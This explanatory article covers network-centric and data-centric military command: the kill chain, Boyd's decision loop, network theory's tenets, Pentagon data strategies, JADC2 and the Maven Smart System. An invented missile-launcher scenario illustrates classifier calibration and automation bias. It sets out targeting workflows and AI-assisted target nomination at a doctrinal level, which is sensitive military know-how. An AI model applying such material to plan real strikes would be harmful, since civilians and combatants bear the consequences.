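# Network-centric and data-centric warfare: information superiority, cognitive superiority and AI decision support

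## How a military decision is made, and what the terms mean

Network-centric warfare and data-centric warfare are approaches to military command in which armed forces seek an advantage from how they handle information as well as from the number and power of their weapons. Network-centric warfare, a theory that US officers and officials developed in the 1990s, holds that linking sensors, commanders and weapons turns an information advantage into combat power. Data-centric warfare emphasises the data themselves, which armed forces keep in a common, machine-readable form so that any authorised person or program can use them, whatever system produced them. More recently, NATO planners have used the term "cognitive superiority" to mean understanding the operating environment, adversaries and the Alliance itself better than an opponent does. Much of the software that now serves these aims is AI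 decision support, which uses machine learning to sort data, identify objects, nominate targets or propose actions for a person to decide on.

Advocates of these approaches expect better and faster decisions. Sceptics doubt that more information removes the uncertainty of war, and other critics fear that humans will keep control in name only. They are all arguing about the same sequence, from a first sighting to an interpretation, an order and an action. In an invented example, a surveillance drone flying at dawn films a long truck with a large tube on its back, parked under trees beside a minor road. It may be a mobile missile launcher, and if it is, it could fire and drive away within the hour.

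### From detection to strike

Someone must have the authority to order a strike on the truck, and the order must reach someone who can carry it out. Both are part of command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), written for members of the US Congress, divides the subject into who commands, what forces, when, where and how. According to the primer, Congress has focused mostly on the "who" (legal authority) and the "how" (the technology that gathers and processes data and transmits orders).

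The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Its usual American form goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps are now in the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The truck would pass through them roughly as follows.

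To *find* the truck, an analyst notices something in the drone's video that matches what commanders have asked for. At this point it is only a potential target. To *fix* it, the staff turn other sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon, which may mean taking a second drone away from another task. They also estimate how long the truck will stay exposed. To *track* it, they keep it in view. If the truck enters a tunnel and two similar trucks come out, they have lost the track and must fix the truck again, or even find it again.

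The *target* step is often the longest. The staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, and estimate the harm to civilians. They then check the strike against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that define when force is allowed), and get approval. To *engage*, they confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to an aircrew, who must receive and understand it. To *assess*, they look again to see whether the strike had the effect they wanted, and recommend another if it did not.

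Identification is part of several of these steps, and the U.S. Air Force divides it into three levels. The staff first establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend. A good photograph may be enough to identify the truck as a launcher but not to tell whether its crew is preparing to fire or hiding, which affects how urgent the strike is.

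Most air strikes on fixed targets go through a planning cycle that begins three or four days ahead. When a launcher appears unexpectedly, the staff use what the doctrine calls dynamic targeting. They follow the same steps but may have to complete them in minutes, working on several at once. For such cases, the doctrine recommends delegating the authority to strike to the headquarters that best understands the situation and can communicate directly with the people operating the weapon. For certain sensitive targets, that authority may rest with someone above the joint force commander.

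*Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) describes the same chain by function instead of by step. Sensors collect, communicators relay, processors analyse, a decider chooses and effectors carry out the choice. A tank crew does all five inside one vehicle. For the launcher, the functions are spread across a drone, an operations centre and an aircraft that may belong to another service with incompatible radios. Each link between them adds delay, and the enemy can jam or destroy it. Much of the argument for networks is that they reduce this delay, while much of the argument against relying on them is that the links are open to attack.

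### Boyd's decision cycle

The kill chain describes what one side does to a target, while the decision cycle, or OODA loop, describes what both sides do to each other. The model comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose briefings shaped American military thought from the 1970s onwards. In it, each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and each action changes what there is to observe next. For example, while the analysts study the truck, its crew may hear the drone, guess what is coming and start the engine.

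Boyd (1987), in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, called orientation the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the picture of the world that people form from their heritage, culture, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. An analyst who spent the previous month looking at decoys, for example, will interpret a truck differently from one who spent it looking at launch sites. Boyd also valued speed, and wanted commanders to operate inside the adversary's loop so that events would change faster than the enemy could make sense of them. Popular accounts focus on this speed and treat the loop as a race that the faster side wins.

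Boyd also complained that after failures such as the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, the usual institutional response was to ask for more sensors, computers and satellites. He preferred cases like that of the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who in the 1967 war had reports, radio links and air reconnaissance but still spent much of his time visiting his subordinates. By listening in on their radio networks, Gavish once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at one brigadier's headquarters. The headquarters had access to the information but was misreading it.

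Price (2024), in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, similarly complains that current American plans still emphasise speed and information over the human side of command. He cites the Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, who counts equating the loop with rapid decision-making as the first misconception about it. But Price thinks Boyd was wrong to dismiss the sensors of his day, since systems such as airborne warning radar later greatly improved commanders' awareness.

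The meaning of "orient" has changed. McGiffin describes it as processing and analysing a threat on the basis of known variables, which a computer can speed up. Boyd's sense of the word includes noticing that the variables are the wrong ones. A claim that software accelerates the decision cycle may therefore be true if "orient" is used in McGiffin's sense without being true in Boyd's.

### Data, information, understanding, decision

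Writers on this subject often use "data", "information" and "understanding" interchangeably, which obscures how much of their disagreement is about the differences between the three.

The drone's camera produces data, in this case pixel values, a time and a set of coordinates. Processing turns the data into information by giving them a form and context that a person can use. The information might be that a vehicle about twelve metres long, carrying a cylinder, has stood at a certain grid reference since 06:10 with its engine warm. Even if all of this is true, the vehicle could still be a drilling rig for a village well.

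Understanding adds an explanation, and with it an expectation about what will happen next. Price writes that no amount of situational awareness will substitute for understanding. An officer who knows this enemy might recall that its launchers travel with a reload vehicle and a command car, neither of which is in sight. The truck may therefore be a decoy, a broken-down launcher or no launcher at all, and the officer would look for different evidence in each case. Even with identical screens, two headquarters can interpret the truck differently.

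A decision adds a purpose, the authority to act and a willingness to accept certain risks, none of which are in the picture. The commander may strike now, keep watching in the hope that the truck leads to a depot, or leave it alone because the road will be full of people by eight. Better understanding makes the consequences of each choice clearer, but it does not settle how many civilian deaths destroying one launcher could justify.

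### What the software contributes

Machine learning is a way of making software by adjusting a program's internal numbers to fit examples, instead of writing out rules for it to follow. To make a classifier, one common product, developers collect many thousands of images that people have given labels such as "launcher", "fuel tanker" or "bus", and adjust the program until its labels mostly match. Given the drone's video, the classifier puts a box round the truck and labels it "launcher", with a confidence score of 0.92.

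Ordinary training does not guarantee that a truck with a "launcher" score of 92 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of being a launcher. A typical classifier computes a raw number for each possible label, then rescales the numbers so that they are all positive and add up to one, as probabilities do. But training favours ever higher scores for the right label on the training images, and a large network can keep producing higher scores long after it has stopped making fewer mistakes on new images.

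A classifier is *calibrated* if, at every score, the share of labels that are correct equals the score, or P(label correct | score = *s*) = *s*. For example, about nine in ten of the objects it labels with a score of 0.9 should be what the label states. Engineers check this on labelled images that they kept out of the training. If only 70 of every 100 objects labelled as launchers with a score of 0.9 are launchers, the classifier is overconfident, and the engineers can fit a correction that turns 0.9 into 0.7. A calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. One that gave every vehicle the same score, equal to the share of launchers in the traffic, would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

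Calibration also holds only in conditions like those in which it was checked. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of launchers and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. On a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, about 99 per cent of its flags are correct. In a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, it flags 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Only about one flag in twelve is then correct, because launchers are much rarer, even though the error rates are the same. New camouflage, snow or a decoy can also make the scores unreliable by changing the error rates themselves. If the developers included no label for drilling rigs, the program has to divide its score for a rig among the labels it has, and may give most of it to "launcher".

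Even a well-calibrated score of 0.92 applies only to the type of vehicle, the second of the Air Force's three levels. It does not measure the crew's intent or whether a strike would be lawful.

A language model, by contrast, generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on very large quantities of writing. A staff officer might use one to condense forty overnight reports about the area into a paragraph, or to draft three options for dealing with the truck. This brings different risks, because a summary can drop the "possibly" from a source's report, or include a detail that appears in none of the forty, and still read just as smoothly. The model's probabilities concern which words are likely to follow which, so they do not measure whether a sentence about the truck is true.

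### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The output of a decision support system always goes to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts these outputs into descriptions (there is a vehicle here), predictions (it will probably move north) and recommendations (strike it with this weapon). The inputs can be very mixed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict, mentions satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

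The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support in two ways. Autonomous weapons are used when a mission is carried out, whereas decision support can be used at almost any stage of targeting, including when target lists are drawn up long beforehand. The two also lead to harm differently. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the drilling rig attacks it, but the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

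The same classifier could be used in either system, so the distinction depends on what the person in between does. The ICRC interprets international humanitarian law as requiring humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and as allowing a commander to use software to inform that judgement but not to replace it. An officer who approves a strike based only on the classifier's label, perhaps because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), still formally makes the decision but exercises little judgement. Blanchard and Bruun accept that, for reasons like this, the two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart in practice.

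### Chronology

In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published *Joint Vision 2010*, which based its picture of future operations on information superiority, meaning more timely, accurate and relevant information than the enemy has, and the ability to deny the enemy the same. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka introduced network-centric warfare to a wider public in 1998 with an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and planning software. In 2021 NATO adopted its Warfighting Capstone Concept, which includes cognitive superiority among its aims. The United States and Iran went to war in 2026.

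## The case for networks: shared information as the source of advantage

Cebrowski and Garstka, an adviser on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argued that links like those between a drone, an operations centre and an aircraft could become the main source of a force's strength. These links also add delay. GCN (1998), a magazine for government computing staff, credited Cebrowski with coining the term "network-centric warfare".

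### From the platform to the network

In *Network Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) urged the armed forces to shift their attention from the platform (a ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries sensors or weapons) to the network, as American companies had done. They wrote that planners should stop treating units as independent and see them as parts of a "continuously adapting ecosystem", in which those who choose badly may not survive. They compared the likely effect of this shift with that of the *levée en masse*, the mass conscription with which revolutionary France changed the scale of war. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation reprinted the core of their argument in its January 2005 booklet *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*.

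The book *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) took the article's comparison with business much further. One of its examples is the retailer Wal-Mart, whose tills recorded about 90 million transactions a week. The company passed the data straight to its suppliers, so when a customer bought a light bulb, General Electric was told at once and made another. Wal-Mart no longer needed a central purchasing department to place orders. The book cites estimates that distribution cost Wal-Mart less than 3 per cent of sales, against 4.5 to 5 per cent for its competitors.

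They thought a military force could work in much the same way, with sensors in place of tills and units that respond to what they see without waiting for headquarters. They also warned against copying business wholesale, and treated such cases as a source of hypotheses. The warning was needed because the crew of a launcher, unlike a shopper at a till, has every reason to hide from a drone. The Marine colonel T. X. Hammes soon disputed the analogy in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, published in the same magazine as the article.

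The military part of the argument starts from the fact that a crew can attack a target only if it is within range of their weapons and they know enough about it to shoot. Suppose, for illustration, that a fighter's missiles reach 60 kilometres but its crew can tell friend from enemy only out to 30. If both areas are circles, the crew can use only a quarter of the area the missiles cover, since (30/60)² = 1/4. If another aircraft sends them reliable identifications out to 60 kilometres, they can use all of it, four times as much as before, with the same missiles. The Air Force tested the idea by comparing F-15 fighters with and without a digital data link, and Alberts and colleagues call the result an "existence proof".

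Their other main example is the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which pools radar data from ships and early-warning aircraft. A ship in this network can fire at an incoming missile using another vessel's data, without revealing its position by switching on its own radar. In one mode, software shows the air defence commander which ships could engage each missile, and the commander chooses. Because there may be too many missiles for the commander to do this in time, the Navy added a mode in which the software assigns the weapons itself. By 1999, the advocates of networks had therefore already met a case in which faster information left a person too little time to decide.

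### Information superiority as doctrine

The theory gave the armed forces a way to achieve information superiority, a goal they had already adopted. *Joint Vision 2010* had made it the basis of four operational concepts: dominant manoeuvre, precision engagement, full-dimensional protection and focused logistics. US doctrine for information operations defined information superiority as the ability to collect, process and disseminate "an uninterrupted flow of information" while exploiting the enemy's flow or denying it to him.

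Alberts and colleagues thought this described only a superior information *position*. They pictured a side's information position as a box whose dimensions are the relevance, accuracy and timeliness of its information, each with a maximum of 100 per cent. Each side tries to enlarge its own box and shrink the other's. They reserved the term "information superiority" for the state in which a force gains a competitive advantage by exploiting its superior position, and compared it with air superiority, which commanders value for what it lets them do.

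Under the older definition, a force can have information superiority and still lose, so evidence is needed to show whether superiority helps. The newer definition counts better information as superiority only if it brings an advantage, which makes the claim that information superiority brings an advantage true by definition.

Later official documents again described information superiority as a position. The Defense Department's *Joint Operations Concepts* of November 2003 called it an imbalance in one's favour "in the information domain", and told US forces to fight for it as a first priority, even before hostilities begin. The Office of Force Transformation added that a force can gain an advantage by needing less information than the enemy. For example, if the launcher's crew move every hour, the analysts need a new location each time, while the crew need to know only that a drone is somewhere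 overhead.

### Speed of command and lock-out

Alberts and colleagues define speed of command as the time it takes to recognise and understand a situation, identify and assess the options, choose one and turn it into orders. This covers most of Boyd's loop. Their main case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Vice Admiral Clemins, who commanded the Seventh Fleet, planned with his subordinates by e-mail, shared graphics and video conference, which cut their planning time from days to hours. The case shows that a network can speed up a headquarters' own work, but no fighting followed, so it does not show how much the time saved would have helped in battle.

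Speed was supposed to lead to "lock-out", another idea from business. VHS gained so many users that shops and film studios stopped supporting Betamax, the rival home video cassette format, and Betamax's makers could no longer recover. In war, lock-out would leave the enemy with no workable way to reach his strategic objectives. A force would achieve it by striking several blows close together, so that the enemy lost options faster than he could think of new ones. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) made this a major goal for the US Navy and Marine Corps, under the name "decision superiority".

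Alberts and colleagues were more careful about lock-out than many of their readers. They called it a hypothesis that was "still unproven", and accepted that speed is irrelevant or harmful in some situations, because a force may end up reacting to its own moves. The comparison with video cassettes is also weak on its main point. Betamax lost because each new VHS customer made VHS more attractive to the next. No similar process takes away an enemy's options, and a losing army has options that a manufacturer lacks, such as dispersing, hiding among civilians or widening the war.

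### The four tenets as a causal chain

The theory took its best-known form in four short statements, or tenets. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the Defense Department had already listed them in a report to Congress in 2001. The Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski directed after he retired from the Navy, repeated them in its 2005 booklet. They form a chain:

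networking → information sharing → shared awareness → self-synchronisation and speed of command → mission effectiveness

The Office calls the tenets a "working hypothesis" that networked forces will outperform those that are not. Some pages later it writes that exercises and combat have "strongly supported" the theory. Testing those claims requires evidence from Iraq and elsewhere, but each causal step in the tenets also depends on assumptions that one can examine without data.

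Networking leads to sharing only if people put what they know on the network. The Office wants everyone who uses information to supply it too, and to post it without delay. But even with a radio link, the unit flying the drone may have rules against releasing its video, or may store it in a format that the aircraft's squadron cannot open.

The claim that sharing information leads to shared awareness (a common understanding of the situation among dispersed units) assumes that people notice what matters and that sharing corrects mistakes more often than it spreads them. Suppose one analyst guesses that the truck under the trees is a launcher, and two other headquarters copy the guess into their own reports. A commander may then see three reports of a launcher that all rest on one guess, and everyone may share the same wrong picture. Alberts and colleagues make the more modest and defensible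 claim that, when information is poor, units that share an understanding of what they do and do not know are better off than units in "isolated ignorance".

Self-synchronisation, the most radical part of the theory, means that units use shared awareness to coordinate with one another without detailed orders from above. In the Office's version, low-level forces operate "nearly autonomously" and give themselves new tasks, guided by the commander's intent, a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve and why. Cebrowski also disliked central control outside the battlefield. In an October 1998 speech that GCN reported, he complained that government's top-down way of building systems brought complexity and high risk for shrinking returns.

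If self-synchronisation works, a second aircraft near the launcher can turn towards it as soon as the truck appears on the shared picture, while headquarters is still drafting an order. Alberts and colleagues report that tactical units in a series of US Navy experiments did coordinate themselves in this way, and that combat power rose significantly. But self-synchronisation assumes that units understand the commander's intent in the same way, have the training and authority to act on it, and do not have conflicting interests. Two crews who see the same truck may both attack it, or each may leave it to the other. A crew may also see the truck but not know that the commander wants to follow it to a depot.

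The last arrow, to mission effectiveness, holds only if better coordination can accomplish the mission. Alberts and colleagues concede that faster command will not make up for too few weapons or unsuitable ones. The Office adds that when both sides have similar networks, other qualities decide the contest, so the advantage lasts only while the enemy is behind.

If each of the four arrows held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The chain is also hard to confirm from victories alone, because a networked force may win through better training, more aircraft or a weak opponent. A researcher who wants to test the theory therefore has to measure sharing and awareness as well.

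### The domains of conflict

*Understanding Information Age Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and colleagues, 2001) divides war into three domains in which these steps take place. The physical domain contains the truck, the drone and the radios. The information domain contains what sensors and people record and pass on, such as the video and the coordinates on a screen, which may not match reality. The cognitive domain is in people's minds and contains the analyst's belief that the truck is a launcher.

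Alberts and colleagues placed decisions in the cognitive domain, where they thought many battles and wars are won or lost. Information reaches this domain only through what they called the filter of human perception, which consists of a person's worldview, knowledge, experience, training and abilities. This filter is close to what Boyd meant by orientation. Planners who now write about cognitive superiority are therefore developing an idea that was already central to the early network theorists' scheme.

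By 2005 the Office of Force Transformation had added a social domain, in which people exchange information, form a common understanding and make decisions together. Awareness belongs to individual minds, so explaining "shared awareness" requires an account of how people come to agree, which the earlier domains lacked. Agreement depends partly on trust, rank and culture. If a junior analyst doubts that the truck is a launcher but is afraid to contradict a colonel, his doubt never reaches the shared picture.

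The domains also help explain why armed forces found some parts of the theory easier to adopt than others. Radios and cables are in the physical domain, where a ministry can buy and count them. Alberts and colleagues call the physical domain the easiest to measure and the attributes of the cognitive domain "extremely difficult" to measure. A programme manager will therefore find it much easier to show that 500 vehicles have new radios than that their crews understand the battle better.

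### Metcalfe's law and its limits

Advocates used Metcalfe's law to argue that networks would bring large gains. The law, named after Ethernet co-inventor Robert Metcalfe, holds that the potential value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members.

The reasoning starts by counting links. Each of *n* units can link to the *n* − 1 others, and each link joins two units, so the number of possible links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten units have 45 possible links, and 100 units have 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Alberts and colleagues count messages from A to B separately from messages from B to A, so their totals are twice as high (90 and 9,900), but the pattern of growth is the same. They mistakenly call this growth exponential. Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of links, whereas exponential growth would multiply the total by a fixed factor with every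 unit added.

The formula gives the number of possible links in a network. The law says that value grows in proportion to this number, which is true only if the average link is worth as much in a large network as in a small one. This is unlikely in a military force. A link between the drone and the aircraft may determine whether the launcher escapes, while a link between a fuel depot and a submarine may carry nothing useful all year.

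Attention also limits the number of useful links. Suppose each of 100 units sends one report a minute to every other unit. Each unit then receives 99 reports a minute, but a duty officer who needs ten seconds to read a report can read only six. If every unit can follow at most six others, *n* units can use at most 6*n*/2 = 3*n* links, which is 30 links for ten units and 300 for a hundred. The number of useful links then grows only in proportion to the number of units, even if more links are available.

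Bandwidth, the amount of data a channel can carry in a given time, is another limit. If ten units share one radio channel and each sends separate messages to all the others, they divide its capacity among 90 streams. With a hundred units there would be 9,900 streams, each with less than a hundredth of the capacity it had before. Broadcasting one message to everybody saves capacity because each unit transmits only once, but the duty officer still has 99 reports to read. Software can merge or rank the reports, but he then depends on how it selects what he sees.

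Alberts and colleagues wrote that tightly coupled links have no value in themselves, and that the goal is whichever arrangement makes the force most effective. At most, Metcalfe's law suggests that a larger network offers more combinations to choose from, but it cannot identify which one is most effective.

### "To network" as a verb

Critics often accused the network theorists of putting too much faith in equipment. Cebrowski replied in his foreword to the 2005 booklet that the noun "network" refers to the technology, which can only be an enabler, while the verb "to network" refers to human behaviour, which he called the main focus. He concluded that the armed forces would have to change their organisation, procedures and decision-making, as well as what they buy.

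Alberts and colleagues had already made this defence in 1999, writing that the theory was "more about networking than networks" and that new technology brings benefits only when organisation and doctrine change with it. They pointed to the Battle of Britain in 1940, when radar gave the defenders a critical advantage because they had also changed their command system to use it.

The reply answers the charge of technophilia, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a networked brigade performs badly, the theory's defenders can say that the soldiers had not yet learned to network. Some advocates went further and resisted defining the theory. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes network-centric warfare as a means, never a goal or a strategy, and asserts that concepts and definitions are "enemies", so that only working definitions are possible. The Office of Force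 Transformation's working hypothesis is more useful because researchers can test it by comparing networked forces with similar forces that lack a network, and they could find that the networked ones do no better.

The Office also denied that networks would remove uncertainty. It quoted Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy at the Naval War College, who called the vision of war with nearly perfect information a "chimera". It agreed that a force must create and use its information advantage amid confusion and error. On this reading, the theory requires only that one side be less confused than the other.

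Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted many of the same ideas in the 2000s under a more modest name, "network-enabled capability". The ministry expected networks to help British forces do existing tasks better, and did not make the network the centre of a new theory of war.

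## The case for data: software that turns information into decisions

A duty officer who can read six reports a minute gains nothing from a network that brings him 99. Even those six may come from systems that use different formats, so he has to retype coordinates from one screen into another before he can compare them. In the early 2000s, Pentagon officials who wanted a networked force began to treat this incompatibility as a separate obstacle and shifted their attention from the links to the data they carried.

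Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, a military software project, from 2017 to 2021, said in 2026 that staffs used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes this estimate, which is his recollection and not a measurement. The paper also describes analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places, while drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded video that nobody watched.

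### The data strategies of 2003 and 2020

For years the Pentagon had tried to give every data element one standard definition across the department. By 2003 its chief information officer's staff had concluded that this was too cumbersome for so large an organisation. The *DoD Net-Centric Data Strategy* (2003) proposed that units describe their data and put them where others could find them. Groups that worked together would agree on a vocabulary, and translation software would handle differences between groups.

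They also wanted to reverse the usual order of work. Intelligence staffs processed and interpreted material before sending it out, but under the new rule they would "post before processing". A drone crew would put raw video into shared storage at once, with a description (metadata) attached. Anyone with permission could then search for the video or subscribe to alerts about new material. The strategy compares the scheme to a library. A registry specifies what each catalogue card must contain, the catalogue holds the completed cards, and the shared storage serves as the shelves.

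In a message network, the sender has to guess who needs a report. Under the 2003 scheme, a planner unknown to the drone crew can find their video, and the strategy was explicitly meant to serve such "unanticipated users". But searching takes time, and raw video gives people more to interpret. The strategy also relied, optimistically, on owners to improve their data once others could see it, and left any further work on quality to individual systems.

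This work remained part of network-centric warfare. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 8320.2* (2004), a directive that followed the strategy, called data "an essential enabler of network-centric warfare". But the effort lost momentum. The blog post *10 years of Net-Centric Data Strategy* (Dan, 2013) praised the strategy as brilliant and said that changes of personnel and other events had drawn attention elsewhere. When the Pentagon published a new data strategy in 2020, Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) reported it as the department's first, although the 2003 strategy had also covered the whole department.

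The new strategy's goals, which the Pentagon released with *Executive Summary: DoD Data Strategy* (2020), are for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. All but "linked" and "secure" were already goals in the 2003 strategy, under the same or nearly the same names, and that strategy covered security under other headings.

In 2003 officials mainly wanted to help people find data. The larger change by 2020 was that they also wanted software to learn from the data and act on them. The 2020 strategy defines a data-centric environment as one in which data are the "primary and permanent asset", separate from the applications that use them, so a program can be replaced while the record of the truck remains. The strategy predicts that training data and the models built from them will increasingly become the department's most valuable digital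 assets. It also says that people too often have to bridge the gaps between systems by hand, which adds delay and error and keeps the department from operating "at machine speed".

### One vehicle, three sensors

Suppose three sensors pick up the truck under the trees. A radar aircraft has followed a vehicle along the road and reports that it stopped at 06:04. The drone films the truck at 06:10, about 100 metres from the position the radar aircraft reported. At 06:15 a listening station detects a short radio transmission from somewhere within two kilometres.

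In a message-passing network, each operator sends a separate report. The drone report gives a military grid reference, the radar report gives latitude and longitude, and the listening station's report is more highly classified and arrives on a separate terminal. Someone in the operations centre has to convert the coordinates, compare the times and work out whether the reports describe one vehicle, two or three. The next headquarters then has to repeat this work. If an analyst later decides that the truck is a drilling rig, someone must send a correction to everyone who received the first report and rely on them to pass it on.

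In a data-centric design, the software keeps a single record of the truck, usually called an object, and attaches all three observations to it. It might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Vehicle 4471 |
| Type | Launcher, score 0.92, no human confirmation yet |
| Position | One grid reference, typical error 19 metres |
| History | Moved along the road until 06:04, stationary since |
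| Sources | Radar track, drone video, radio intercept (possible match) |
| Access | Radio intercept visible only to users with a higher clearance |

Any authorised program can query this object. A map can display it, a planning tool can look for aircraft within reach, and a third program can search for other vehicles that came down the same road. When the analyst changes "launcher" to "drilling rig", all of them get the correction.

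The 19 metres come from combining two sensors. Suppose the error in position along the road has a standard deviation of 20 metres for the drone and 60 metres for the radar. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each position by one over the square of its standard deviation, which gives the drone nine times the weight of the radar. The combined standard deviation is 1/√(1/20² + 1/60²), or about 19 metres. The radar therefore hardly improves the position estimate, and is useful mainly because it shows where the truck came from.

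The calculation assumes that both sensors saw the same truck. Two readings of one truck would typically differ by about 63 metres (√(20² + 60²)), and by 100 metres or more about one time in nine. A gap of 100 metres could therefore come from one truck or from two parked 100 metres apart. If the software wrongly merges the readings, a real truck disappears from the map, and if it wrongly keeps them separate, a commander may send an aircraft after a vehicle that does not exist.

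A data-centric design therefore depends on several things that a network does not supply, including common definitions. If the drone unit counts reload vehicles as launchers and the radar unit does not, a query for launchers will return launchers and reload vehicles together. The 2020 strategy calls for a shared data dictionary to prevent this, which revives part of a task the department had failed at before 2003.

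Another is identity matching. The Department of Defense wanted globally unique identifiers so that programs could link records reliably. But these identify records, and an enemy truck has no identifier that every sensor can read, so a person or a program still has to infer that two records concern the same truck.

Access rights are harder to manage once the data are combined. An allied officer may be allowed to see the truck's position but not the radio intercept, and facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. The strategy therefore calls for fine-grained permissions attached to the data and regular checks on what the combined data reveal.

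The design also needs provenance, a record of where each item came from and what people or programs did to it. If a second headquarters copies the drone's position into its own report, a program that mistakes the copy for an independent sighting will reduce the stated error from 20 metres to 14 (20/√2), although nobody has looked at the truck again. Good provenance lets the program recognise the copy and ignore it. Otherwise, a shared store will spread the mistake faster than messages would, because every program that queries the object receives the understated error.

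### JADC2: sense, make sense, act

The 2020 strategy named joint operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as one of the first uses for better data. The programme for these operations was Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, to which the Pentagon later added a C for "combined", meaning with allies. Vergun (2022) reported in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* that its official aim was to connect any sensor to any shooter. Officials compared the goal to the ride-hailing service Uber, according to a Congressional Research Service study published in USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The comparison leaves out the enemy, who would try to jam the military's communications.

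The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and integrating data from every domain. "Make sense" means analysing the data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy will do, with machine learning to speed up the work. "Act" means making a decision and passing it on. These functions resemble Boyd's loop with the last two steps merged, and the strategy keeps his aim of operating inside the adversary's decision cycle.

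JADC2 kept the seven data goals and added a "data fabric", a set of common interfaces through which users can find and exchange data held in many separate systems. The summary restates the original complaint in a new form, warning that the growing volume of data threatens to overwhelm the force's means of collecting and combining them, and that existing decision processes are too slow. One of its remedies is to approve some actions in advance, to be taken when specified events occur. A commander might, for example, authorise strikes on any confirmed launcher in a certain valley. The commander would then make the judgement before anyone had seen the launcher, and much would depend on who or what confirmed that it was one.

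Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022) criticised the public summary for giving few details of how all this would happen. Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and had not specified concrete goals for tracking progress. According to CSIS, the office also found that the services were duplicating work and that rules on data were restrictive.

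### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is now the most widely used piece of this design. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes an early demonstration in which a start-up was paid $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on drone video whenever a certain object appeared. Special forces in Somalia found the first fielded version useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements more than half its detections were wrong. From 2018, Palantir and others built a platform to show detections alongside other data. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, including 267 on the busiest day.

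CSIS pieced together how the system works from Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's book, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Much of its account therefore comes from people who built, bought or sell the system. The system would handle the truck roughly as follows.

The software first takes in the feeds. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Connecting every pair directly would take 15,931 interfaces (179 × 178/2), whereas translating each source into one common form takes 179. Nobody would need every pair, but the difference helps explain why a common form is appealing. Blaze Media, a US media company, describes Maven's common form as an "ontology", a database of objects, their properties and the links between them, much like the record for vehicle 4471.

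Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything they recognise. With classifiers like these, someone has to choose a threshold, the confidence score above which a box appears. At a threshold of 0.5, the truck might be one of forty boxes on the screen. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might leave only the truck and three others, but a launcher under a camouflage net that scored 0.7 would lose its box. The threshold therefore affects what analysts look at before they have made any judgement. CSIS does not explain how Maven displays the scores or who sets the threshold.

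An analyst reviews the label and, if he agrees, can nominate the truck as a target. For this step, Palantir sells a tool called Target Workbench, a board with columns for the stages of targeting. Users attach intelligence to each target and move the target across the board from identification to execution and evaluation.

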